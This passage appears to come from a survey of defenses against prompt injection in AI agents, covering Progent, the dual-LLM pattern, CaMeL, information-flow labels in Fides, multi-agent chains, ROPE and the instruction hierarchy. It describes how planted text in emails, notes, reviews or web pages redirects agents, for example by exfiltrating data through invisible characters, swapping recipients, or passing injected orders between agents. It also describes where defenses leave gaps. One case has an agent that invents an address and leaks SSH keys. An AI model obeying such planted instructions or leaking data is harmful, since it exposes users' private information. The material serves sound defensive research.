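A longer task gives a system more chances to set a wrong permission. If each call has a 95% chance of having the right permission, and the errors are independent, every permission will be right in 86% of three-call tasks and 70% of seven-call tasks. Tasks average about 3.5 calls in AgentDojo and about 7.1 in *AgentDyn*.

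In practice the errors are not independent, because Progent derives each set of rules from the previous one. Suppose the TODO email also includes an instruction to post the summary in a team channel, but the model has just limited Slack messages to "alice". That change took effect without approval because it narrowed the permissions, but undoing it would expand them. If the system rejects expansions, the agent can't post to the channel, and any later step that needs the channel's reply also fails. Even if the system accepts all expansions, a model must first detect that the rules need to change.

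*AgentDyn* attributes Progent's failures to inaccurate permissions, which the model assigns when it has many tools to choose from. Over a long task, these errors build up until the rules block almost every useful tool. Ma and colleagues found that Progent preserves benign utility on AgentDojo, but that its utility falls below 7% on AgentDyn's tasks. A tool filter can block useful tools from the start, because it removes tools that seem irrelevant to the request but turn out to be necessary later.

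### What untrusted text can still change

A fixed plan controls which calls the agent makes but not everything the calls contain. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, taken from the user's recent mail. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send the reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The assistant would still make exactly the planned calls, and even a user who checks the reply before it is sent could miss the hidden data.

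Rules about parameters help when the right value is known in advance. In Progent's Slack example, a rule can fix the recipient, but it has to allow any message text because nobody knows the summary until the agent has read the mail. When the recipient also comes from untrusted text, like the payee on a bill, a rule written beforehand can't specify it.

Li and colleagues describe an AgentDojo run in which every call and parameter was correct, but text planted in hotel reviews still changed the agent's final answer. Progent does not cover attacks on the answer, and DRIFT stops them only if its detector finds the planted text. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it, and that a person reading it would be misled too.

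## Two models and a program between them

Under most of the plans and permission rules described so far, the model that calls the tools also reads what they return. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and calls tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools and moves values between the two models.

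### Summarizing an email without reading it

When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model receives only variable names and a signal from the controller that a step is finished, as in Costa and colleagues' examples.

| Step | Privileged model's output | Controller's action | What the privileged model has not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the latest email and call it VAR1 | Fetches the email and stores it | The email, which has not arrived yet |
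| 2 | Have the quarantined model summarize VAR1 | Puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2 | The sender, the subject and the text |
| 3 | Show the user "Your latest email, summarized: VAR2" | Replaces the name with the summary and displays it | The email and the summary |

An ordinary agent would also take step 1 without seeing the email, but it would have the text in its context for steps 2 and 3. If the email contained only a link to a shared document, the ordinary agent could open the document. The privileged model cannot see the email, so it would request a summary of the link instead. It also cannot compare the summary with the email, so the user may get a wrong or manipulated summary. In return, an order in the email to delete all mail reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for deleting anything.

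The pattern can also handle the harder request that opens Willison's article, to update a TODO list with the action items in the latest email from Julia. The privileged model fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the items, and adds the content of the resulting variable to the list. The agent treats the items only as values and does not carry them out as instructions.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model and undo the protection.

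### What a checked answer restores

In Willison's design, the privileged model can read the quarantined model's answer only after the controller has checked that the answer belongs to a fixed set, as in the map-reduce pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) notes that such restricted answers let an agent complete some data-dependent tasks.

The privileged model can then choose between branches the user has foreseen, such as adding or not adding a meeting to the calendar. A checked answer can also fix some of the blind steps in the table. For example, the quarantined model could first classify the email as "text", "only a link" or "empty". If the answer were "only a link", the privileged model could open the linked document before requesting a summary.

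By combining the answers to *k* questions that each have *m* possible answers, the privileged model can distinguish up to *m*<sup>*k*</sup> situations, or eight with three yes-or-no questions. But an attacker who controls the email can make the agent act as if it were in any of these situations.

### How an attacker can redirect a document

As with a fixed plan, an attacker can still change the values that go into the calls. Google DeepMind researchers pointed this out in the 2025 paper that introduced CaMeL, a system built on Willison's pattern. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepts the criticism and retells their example. In it, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the document the colleague had requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the colleague's address and the document's name.

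The privileged model finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent still makes the calls the privileged model chose, but the document goes to the attacker.

### CaMeL's program and its interpreter

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, adds a check on where each value came from and where it is going. Before any tool runs, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. If the user wants to remind a colleague about tomorrow's meeting, and the colleague's address is in the latest email, the program might look like this:

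```python
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the colleague's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Reminder", body="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

In the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a value formatted as an email address. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model never reads the email or the address.

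A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value and tracks which values the program computed from which others. *CaMeLoT* (2026) divides the tags into *Sources*, which record where the value came from, and *Readers*, which record who may read it. The subject and body of the reminder come from the program itself, so they are trusted. The email comes from outside, and the address gets the same source tag because the quarantined model took it from the email.

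Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny". For a task like this one, Willison suggests that fetching email should always be allowed, and sending it only if the recipient is trusted. The reminder goes out if the address is already on a list of trusted contacts; otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

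The record of permitted readers protects the document in the earlier example, because a policy can require that everyone who receives a document is on its record. The attacker's address is not, so the interpreter blocks the call even though it was part of the program. The restriction also applies to anything the agent derives from private data. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the interpreter tags the user's notes as private and an email as public. An answer from the quarantined model counts as private if any of its inputs was, so a summary that draws on both texts is private.

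### Branches in the program and plans revised later

A CaMeL program can contain if-statements and loops as well as calls. The privileged model could write a program that adds a meeting to the calendar if the quarantined model finds one in the email, and files the email otherwise. The email then determines which call the interpreter makes, but both calls were in the program before the quarantined model read it. If the email instead asks for a copy of the budget, an ordinary agent could revise its plan and look for the file. The CaMeL program has no call for that, so it files the email.

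Kolluri and colleagues write that in CaMeL "the plan cannot depend on dynamically obtained tool results". This is roughly true if "the plan" means the program's text, but false if it means the calls the agent actually makes.

Measurements of real programs show that branching is common. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo tasks average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 conditional branches in about 52 lines of code. It describes 79.4% of these branches as deterministic tests on values within the program, and most of the programs as nearly linear. These averages don't show how often a tool result decides the next call.

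*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that lists a cooling unit's sensors. The program first requests a record for the unit, then opens the file of sensor names only if the record shows at least one sensor and gives a file path. The first tool's result therefore determines whether the second tool runs. The paper states the general rule that untrusted data can select among the branches already in a CaMeL program but can't add new ones.

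CaMeL can therefore complete a data-dependent task if its program has a suitable branch for every state of the data. This is consistent with Costa and colleagues' result that a planner that never sees tool results can complete only data-independent tasks. Their planner has to produce the tool calls directly, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes a program, and the interpreter uses the data to determine the calls.

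Even the program's text is not always fixed. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL has a retry loop that runs outside the checked interpreter and depends on error messages from earlier rounds. The privileged model can therefore write a new program after an error, which is a limited form of revision. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce what they reveal, but *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that this censoring has no formal guarantee.

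*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, a system that goes further and writes additional programs in response to data. The paper credits this with letting ELBA complete more tasks. ELBA's retries are safer than CaMeL's in one respect. It retries a program only when an automatic check of the code fails, and the check runs before any tool call, so the error can't contain anything from a tool result.

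### How much a fixed program can hand over

In principle, a program written in advance could carry out a whole TODO list by looping over the lines, having the quarantined model choose a tool and arguments for each one, and making the call. Anyone who could add a line to the list could then choose the agent's actions, even though the program's text would never change. Foerster and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to programs in which the quarantined model controls no part of the sequence of calls. In a program like this one, only the policies could block an attacker's tool calls.

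Branches also make it harder to track where values came from. Suppose a program sets a variable called `urgent` to false, and changes it to true only if the quarantined model answers yes. If the model answers no, the variable stays false. CaMeL's interpreter may then still treat that value as trusted, although an attacker could have chosen the model's answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system, which extends this interpreter, has the same fault.

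The separation between the two models can also break down when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

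Their remedy splits each request one agent sends another into a written instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and a set of variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The receiving agent must therefore plan without seeing the variables' contents, just as the first one does. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, this lowered benign utility by an average of 3.2 points more than running CaMeL separately in each agent did.

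### Steps that nobody foresaw

Running CaMeL in each agent had already reduced utility by far more than that. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 AssetOpsBench tasks, in which one agent directs four specialized ones, and had a language model judge the results. Across five models, benign utility fell by 21.6 points on average. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and so about 27 points for the other three. Part of the loss therefore seems to depend on how well a model writes programs. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and CaMeL, so the test is not fully independent.

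Most of the failures happened because the privileged model wrote the whole program before any data came back. In some tasks, a result showed that the agent needed to take a step that the program did not contain. *AgentDyn* gives the same explanation for why CaMeL completed none of that benchmark's tasks. All of them require the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

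A login notice is common enough that a program could allow for it. Foerster and colleagues tested how much such preparation helps agents that operate a computer through its screen, where pop-ups and unexpected windows often appear. They instructed the privileged model to write programs that look at the screen and check an assumption about it before acting. They also told the model about common obstacles, such as cookie banners, and gave it a function for checking assumptions. The resulting programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

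This preparation raised the isolated agent's single-attempt success rate from 6.7% to 41.7% on 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. Both versions of the agent used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, to read the screen. The privileged model was equally isolated in both, so the 35-point gain came from better programs and better ways of checking the screen.

The 60 tasks seem to be the ones that UI-TARS had solved without isolation, because the numbers match after excluding 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. If so, the isolated agent still failed more than half of them in a single attempt. Foerster and colleagues also report that isolation retains up to 57% of the performance of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. In a single attempt, the agent completed 28.4% of the tasks.

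### Unknown formats and hidden errors

A program can also fail because the privileged model assumed the wrong format for a tool result. An ordinary agent calls a calendar tool, finds that each event has a field called "start_time", and uses that name in its next step. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that extracts the time before it has seen any event. If it writes "start" instead, the program stops with an error or returns nothing.

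The standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench do not specify the format of the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of these formats before CaMeL reached reasonable utility, and they report that the original CaMeL evaluation needed the same addition. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. The 21.6-point loss was measured with the descriptions in place, so missing formats should explain little of it. Writing the descriptions would be harder for tools whose results vary or change without notice. The program can pass a messy result to the quarantined model and ask for it in a fixed format, but the agent then relies on an answer that nobody checks.

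Some errors do not stop the program. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or period requested and returned data for a similar one. The calling program continued because the privileged model had written it before the reply arrived, without a check for substituted data. The user could then receive a well-formed answer about the wrong machine or period.

The sensor program described earlier contains a fallback that could cause the same problem. The user names a site called MAIN, but if MAIN is missing from the list of sites, the program looks for the cooling unit at the first site listed. It also has the quarantined model report whether the tool results contain enough information, but never uses that report. The program's final check, that the answer lists the sensor names found in the file, would not detect that the file belonged to another site.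 Some of these errors are avoidable, since a better program could stop if the site was missing, but the privileged model has to anticipate each one.

### Calls that a policy blocks

CaMeL can also fail on a task even when the program is correct, because a policy can block one of its calls. In the reminder example, if the colleague's address comes from an email and is not on a trusted list, the policy stops the message until the user approves it, even if the address is genuine. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched all policies off, so their 21.6 points include no losses of this kind. A deployed system with policies could lose more.

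How much more depends on who writes the policies and how strict they are. Foerster and colleagues point out that writing policies takes expert knowledge of each setting and that no method exists for deriving them automatically. Users also differ in what they are willing to share. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They attribute the loss to policies that block harmless actions, but the figure does not separate blocked calls from failures of the plan.

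They also identify an avoidable cause. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program without information about the policies, so it may choose a route that a policy forbids even when a permitted one exists. In the reminder example, it might have taken the colleague's address from the user's contacts instead of the email.

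## Labels that follow the data

CaMeL tracks where each value came from, but only inside a program written before any data arrive. Information-flow control, a 1970s technique for tracking data through computer systems, also works for an agent that plans one step at a time. The agent reads results and revises its plan as an undefended agent would, while ordinary software labels everything the agent reads. These labels determine which calls the agent may still make.

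### Labels and the join rule

Costa and colleagues use labels with two parts. The first records whether the data are trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*), and the second lists the people who may read the data. An email from Dana to Bob could have the label (*U*, {Bob, Dana}).

When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, software computes the new label with an operation called the join, written ⊔. The result is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For four people *A* to *D*, this gives

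$$(T, \{A,B,C\}) \sqcup (U, \{B,C,D\}) = (U, \{B,C\})$$

A join never relaxes a label, so taint spreads from untrusted data to everything the agent derives from it.

The join is easy to apply in a program, where an interpreter can track which two numbers a sum depends on. A language model gives no record of which parts of its context affected its output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the join of the labels of everything in the context, so one untrusted email among forty trusted messages makes the output untrusted. They mention but don't use a more permissive method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those alone and joins only their labels.

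The cautious rule flags many harmless actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built on these labels, detects untrusted data reaching an action. Fides reported such a flow in 94 of 140 control scenarios that had none. The paper's own detector made one such error, but it assesses influence case by case and missed some real flows. A cautious rule is meant to prevent such misses.

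### Trusted action and permitted flow

Labels block nothing until software checks them against a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies.

The first, which can be called *trusted action*, applies to consequential calls, such as payments or deletions. Let *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> be the trust label of the decision to call the tool, and *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> to *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> the trust labels of its arguments. The call may run only if

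$$\ell_0 \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T$$

The second, *permitted flow*, applies to calls that send data to someone. If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set who would receive them, the call may run only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the second policy. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who wants the figures but may not see them yet. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

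This check prevents a leak even though there is no attacker. It would also stop a reply to Marco about lunch, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what the reply contains.

Requiring only permitted flow does not prevent prompt injection, because an injected email could still make the agent delete a file or send Marco something he is already allowed to read. Requiring only trusted action lets the agent share data with new people if the decision comes from trusted text, on the assumption that the user intended to share it. For a particular tool, developers can require both conditions or accept either one.

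Microsoft also describes experimental support for these labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Files and issues from public code repositories get the labels "public" and "untrusted", while those from private repositories get "private" and "trusted". An agent that has read both a public issue and private code has an untrusted, private context and may not post publicly. This stops a known attack in which an attacker uses a public issue to request the contents of a private repository. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption. The rule also blocks work that spans both, such as answering a public bug report with a harmless fact from private code.

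### One email that blocks every later action

Suppose Bob tells his agent, "Send my boss a summary of my latest email, and add a dentist appointment on Tuesday at ten." The agent uses what Costa and colleagues call a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context. The policy is trusted action. The calendar is trusted because it contains only Bob's own entries.

| Step | Agent's call | Context when the agent chooses the call | Outcome |
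|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the calendar for Tuesday | Trusted | Runs; the context stays trusted |
| 2 | Read the latest email | Trusted | Runs; the context becomes untrusted |
| 3 | Send the summary to the boss | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 4 | Create the dentist appointment | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 5 | Tell Bob what happened | Untrusted | Runs, because the policy does not count an answer to the user as consequential |

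The model chose the call with the email in its context, so the software can't rule out that the email affected the choice, even though the day, the hour and the dentist all came from Bob. The email may be ordinary, but an injection in it could have asked the agent to book Wednesday instead.

The loss depends on the order of the steps. If the agent had created the appointment before opening the email, the call would have passed. Bob could also make the second request in a new conversation, which starts with a trusted context.

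A policy that accepts either condition would restore only some of the blocked calls. The agent could send the summary back to the email's sender, who is already allowed to read its contents, but not to Bob's boss, who is not among the email's readers.

### How Fides keeps the context trusted

Fides keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context for as long as possible. When a tool returns a result, software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields. In a list of bank transactions, for example, it might see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions, which outsiders can write. The simpler planner described earlier, which stores every result under a name, would hide the whole list.

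With Fides, Bob's request goes through:

1. The agent reads the latest email, and Fides stores the body as `#email`.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarize `#email`. Fides stores the answer as `#summary`, with the email's label.
3. The planner sends `#summary` to the boss.
4. The planner creates the dentist appointment.

In step 3, the decision and the recipient are trusted because the planner chose them without seeing the email. Only the message text is untrusted. The strict version of trusted action would block this call because it requires every argument to be trusted. But each argument has its own label, so a developer can instead write a policy that requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. The email can then distort what the boss reads, but it can't affect step 4.

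Some tasks require the planner to read a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. Fides therefore adds a type to the label to record how much information a value can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. Constrained decoding limits the quarantined model to output that fits the required type. When the planner expands the answer, its context becomes untrusted, but the email can affect that context only through a yes or no. A policy may still allow the planner to create a calendar event under those conditions.

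Labeling the planner's context also helps Fides avoid the fault in CaMeL's interpreter, in which a variable can stay trusted after a branch that an attacker influenced. A Fides planner must read an answer before branching on it, and reading the answer changes the context's label. Later calls therefore have the stricter label too.

If Bob's email says "do whatever Dana needs", a yes or no answer is not enough, and the planner has to expand the whole email. This makes the planner's context untrusted, which blocks any consequential call that needs a trusted decision. After that, Fides shows further results with the same label in full, because hiding them would no longer protect anything. A planner should therefore finish all the work it can before it expands free text.

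The confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who sees that the agent has created a meeting may still infer that an email asked for one. To prevent this, a policy would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues consider such a policy too restrictive.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran both planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4o and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The table shows benign utility in percent, averaged over five runs, and "Basic" means the basic planner. The last column shows the share of tasks they classed as data independent. An ideal model should be able to complete these tasks with Fides under their policies.

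| Suite | GPT-4o: basic, no policies | GPT-4o: basic, policies | GPT-4o: Fides, policies | o1: basic, no policies | o1: basic, policies | o1: Fides, policies | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
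| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average of suites | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 |

The paper reports that Fides completes more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. These figures give each suite equal weight. If each task counts equally instead, the GPT-4o gain is about 11 points. Compared with an agent that has no defense, Fides with policies has a completion rate 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

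Another figure in the paper, a loss of 6.3%, measures only the effect of the added machinery. With policy checks off, Fides scored 6.3 points below the basic planner. This result is for o1, a detail missing from the introduction. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7 points, because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

The two models therefore lose points for different main reasons. GPT-4o loses about 24 of its 34 points to the machinery and 10 to the policies, while o1 loses about 6 to the machinery and 17 to the policies. Newer models would probably lose even fewer points to the machinery, but a planner that never made a mistake would still lose points to the policies. In banking and Slack, the share of tasks o1 completed was already within three points of the share that are data-independent.

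On travel tasks, Fides did worse than the basic planner under the same policies. Costa and colleagues explain that many of these tasks need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential data leaks. The basic planner can still use those tools, so Fides has to handle variables for no benefit.

The quarantined model and the option to expand variables matter much more for o1 than for GPT-4o. A planner that has neither and only passes variables averaged 45.9% with GPT-4o under the policies, four points below Fides. With o1 it averaged 20.2%, 40 points below. Its instructions were to stop if it needed to inspect hidden data. GPT-4o seems to have guessed more often than o1, and lucky guesses count toward the AgentDojo score.

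Some failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but GPT-4o requested the list of all channels and made its context untrusted. In a Workspace task about a password-reset link, the planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest telling planners about labels and policies so they can choose steps the policies allow. Kolluri and colleagues later compared Fides with such a planner and counted how often each needed a person's approval.

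The policies stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues count as a real injection. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against Fides, both running GPT-4o. With checks on, AgentDojo still recorded three successes against Fides, but Costa and colleagues inspected and discounted them. More generally, they discount cases where AgentDojo counts a call that the policy blocked, or where the policy allows the attacker's action. Fides with policies completed 50.2% of user tasks under attack, almost the same as when it was not under attack.

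These results come from fairly loose policies. The payment policy required the decision to pay to be trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments, so an attacker who changed the account number on a bill could still receive the money. With the strict version of trusted action, Fides would block payment of any bill whose account number came from an untrusted file, which would lower benign utility. Costa and colleagues also left constrained decoding out of the tested version because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. A version that accepted yes-or-no answers might complete more of the tasks that need such an answer only to choose the next step.

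### Who decides what is trusted

A join only combines labels that someone has already assigned. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it, and trusted otherwise. If any attack used the body of an email, for example, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. This gives a clear baseline for a benchmark, but developers of a real system have no complete list of attacks.

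In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions, but the amounts and dates were labeled as trusted. GPT-4o classified one payment as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading any description. The policy allowed the change because the context was still labeled as trusted. In a real bank account, however, an outsider who sends a payment also chooses its amount, so trusting amounts is risky.

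Labels can also be too broad. If all email is labeled untrusted, the agent treats a message from Bob's boss like one from a stranger, even when the mail system can verify the sender. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the loss of utility under information-flow control as an open problem. It suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, might justify less restrictive labels.

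*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases trust on verified sources. Before the task starts, a model reads Bob's request and identifies the sources he named, such as Dana's email. Software then checks the sensitive arguments of each call that changes something or sends data out. For many of these arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, the value must appear word for word in the request, in a message from a verified source that Bob named, or in his own protected records. An attacker can claim to be Dana in an email but can't send it from her verified address.

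On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks without an attack, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. PFI, a defense that hides untrusted fields from the planner much as Fides does, completed 15.0%. In one task with no attacker, the user asked the agent to send SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers and code repositories, to a person whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid all the addresses, so the planner invented one and leaked the keys by sending them to the wrong place.

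ROPE gives a weaker guarantee than trusted action, because it lets the planner read untrusted text and choose actions based on it. An injection could still make the agent take an unwanted action with values that the rules accept. The word-for-word check also rejects some correct values, such as a total the agent calculated from trusted numbers. In the static test with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases.

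### A chain of three agents

The join rule has larger effects when agents give work to one another. Suppose Bob asks an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, to register him for a conference if places are left. A research agent can browse the web, and a booking agent can fill in forms and pay. If each agent reads the messages it receives in full, the labels develop as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads Bob's request, so its context and its instruction to the research agent are trusted.
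2. The research agent reads the conference website. Its context becomes *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*, and so does its report.
3. The orchestrator reads the report, and its own context becomes untrusted.
4. The orchestrator tells the booking agent to register Bob. This instruction is untrusted, so the booking agent's context is too, and the policy blocks the registration.

Rewording the report or having another model summarize it does not help, because every step adds a join and no join turns *U* back into *T*. Every other agent takes its instructions from the orchestrator, so after step 3 none of them can act on a new instruction from it, even for a request unrelated to the registration. The set of permitted readers shrinks in the same way. If another agent reports a figure that only Bob and his accountant may read, then only they may read the orchestrator's later messages.

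What the orchestrator can still do depends on the form of the report and on how much of it the orchestrator reads.

| Report from the research agent | What the orchestrator reads | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Text derived only from trusted sources, such as a protected company database | The full text | Any action that the trusted-action policy covers |
| A value from the web, such as the fee | The variable's name | An action already chosen, if the policy allows this argument to be untrusted |
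| A yes or no, or an item from a fixed list | The answer | A branch the orchestrator has foreseen, if the policy accepts answers of this type |
| Free text from the web | The full text | More reading, an answer to Bob, or a message to permitted readers if the policy accepts permitted flow alone |

Bob's registration can therefore still succeed. The research agent returns a yes or no about free places and stores the fee in a variable. The orchestrator reads only the answer and tells the booking agent to register Bob, passing on the fee by the variable's name. The website can give false information about the places or the fee, but it can't substitute a different action. But if the website asks visitors to create an account first, the orchestrator would have to read that instruction as free text. The booking agent could then continue only if a person endorsed the text as trusted.

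When one agent hands data to another, it must pass on both the label and the variable. Otherwise the next agent may treat the whole message as its user's words, as happened in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of three CaMeL agents. The ELBA system in *Language-Based Agent Control* avoids this by returning a subagent's output as a labeled value, which the outer agent can't read without making its own label stricter. The subagent can also call tools if its label permits the call, so a research agent could read one web page and open another, which a quarantined model without tools can't do.

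### Measurements with several agents

The labels in Bob's example follow from the join rule and were not measured. The closest published measurements each cover part of the problem.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated the spread of labels without using a language model. In most of the simulations, at least five agents shared a task of 20 tool calls, and some of the calls returned sensitive data. An agent that handled sensitive data, even if it only passed the data on, kept the strict label for the rest of the task. As a proxy for lost work, the paper used the share of calls that introduced the strict label or ran under it. This share doesn't measure how many tasks failed, because a policy might still allow many of those calls.

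Sending every message through a central orchestrator was the worst of the four standard layouts. With five agents and four sensitive calls, it added about 5 percentage points to the loss compared with an ideal layout, in which agents exchange data directly wherever the task requires it. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3, while a network linking all agents matched the ideal. The orchestrator layout does worst because the central agent picks up the label of everything it forwards and passes that label on. In Bob's case, if the research agent reported directly to the booking agent, the orchestrator could still act on his other requests, but a booking agent that read the full report would be blocked.

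The loss also fell when Gregory and colleagues divided the work among more agents or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Both changes keep the label away from agents that don't need the data. But more agents mean more connections to monitor, and in a fully connected network the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout did not eliminate the loss, because their model had no way to relax a label.

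In real systems, a label may not reach the next agent. In 30 scenarios from *Ghost in the Agent* where untrusted data passed between sessions or agents, Fides detected only 5 of the flows. This is probably because Fides tracks labels within one agent's conversation, so a label is lost unless something carries it to the next conversation.

In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested labels that follow work from one agent to the next, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the defense's main model. Their system holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole workflow. Across four benchmarks, it completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, about 4 to 5 points fewer than the same agents without a defense. The average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7%.

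That small loss does not show how much an agent would lose under strict labels. SafeFlow uses a language model to help assign labels, so it can miss an attack at that stage. Its rules also release an action if the task needs it and its target is authorized, whereas a strict join would keep it blocked. Many of the attacks are harmful requests from users, which are a different problem from instructions planted in a web page.

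*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many legitimate tasks a strict rule can block and how many an exception can restore. With a label-based defense, a small test system with several agents completed 67% of legitimate tasks. With an audited way to promote data from untrusted to trusted, it completed all of them, and the paper reports no loss of protection.

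## Models trained to rank instructions by source

Labels restrict what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text. In another approach, model developers train the model to recognize whose instructions to follow and don't restrict the agent with software. The agent can read an email in full, revise its plan and call any tool, so it avoids most of the losses described so far, but its safety depends on the model choosing correctly every time.

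### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed ranking instructions by the type of message they arrive in. The developer's system message ranks highest, then the user's message, then tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

Many lower-ranked instructions don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call an instruction aligned if it shares the goals or constraints of those above it, and misaligned otherwise. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned. An order to sell a car for $1 is misaligned, and so is a harmless question about the Navier-Stokes equation, because it has nothing to do with cars. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't proceed without following them.

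To create training examples for aligned instructions, a model splits a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into parts and puts them in messages of different rank. The model being trained learns to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it mostly learns to give the answer it would have given without seeing them.

Wallace and colleagues treated tool output more strictly, assuming for training that every instruction in it is misaligned, even though their examples of aligned instructions include a web page's "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score". They trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the main model to answer as if the planted text were absent. They list this assumption as something to refine later.

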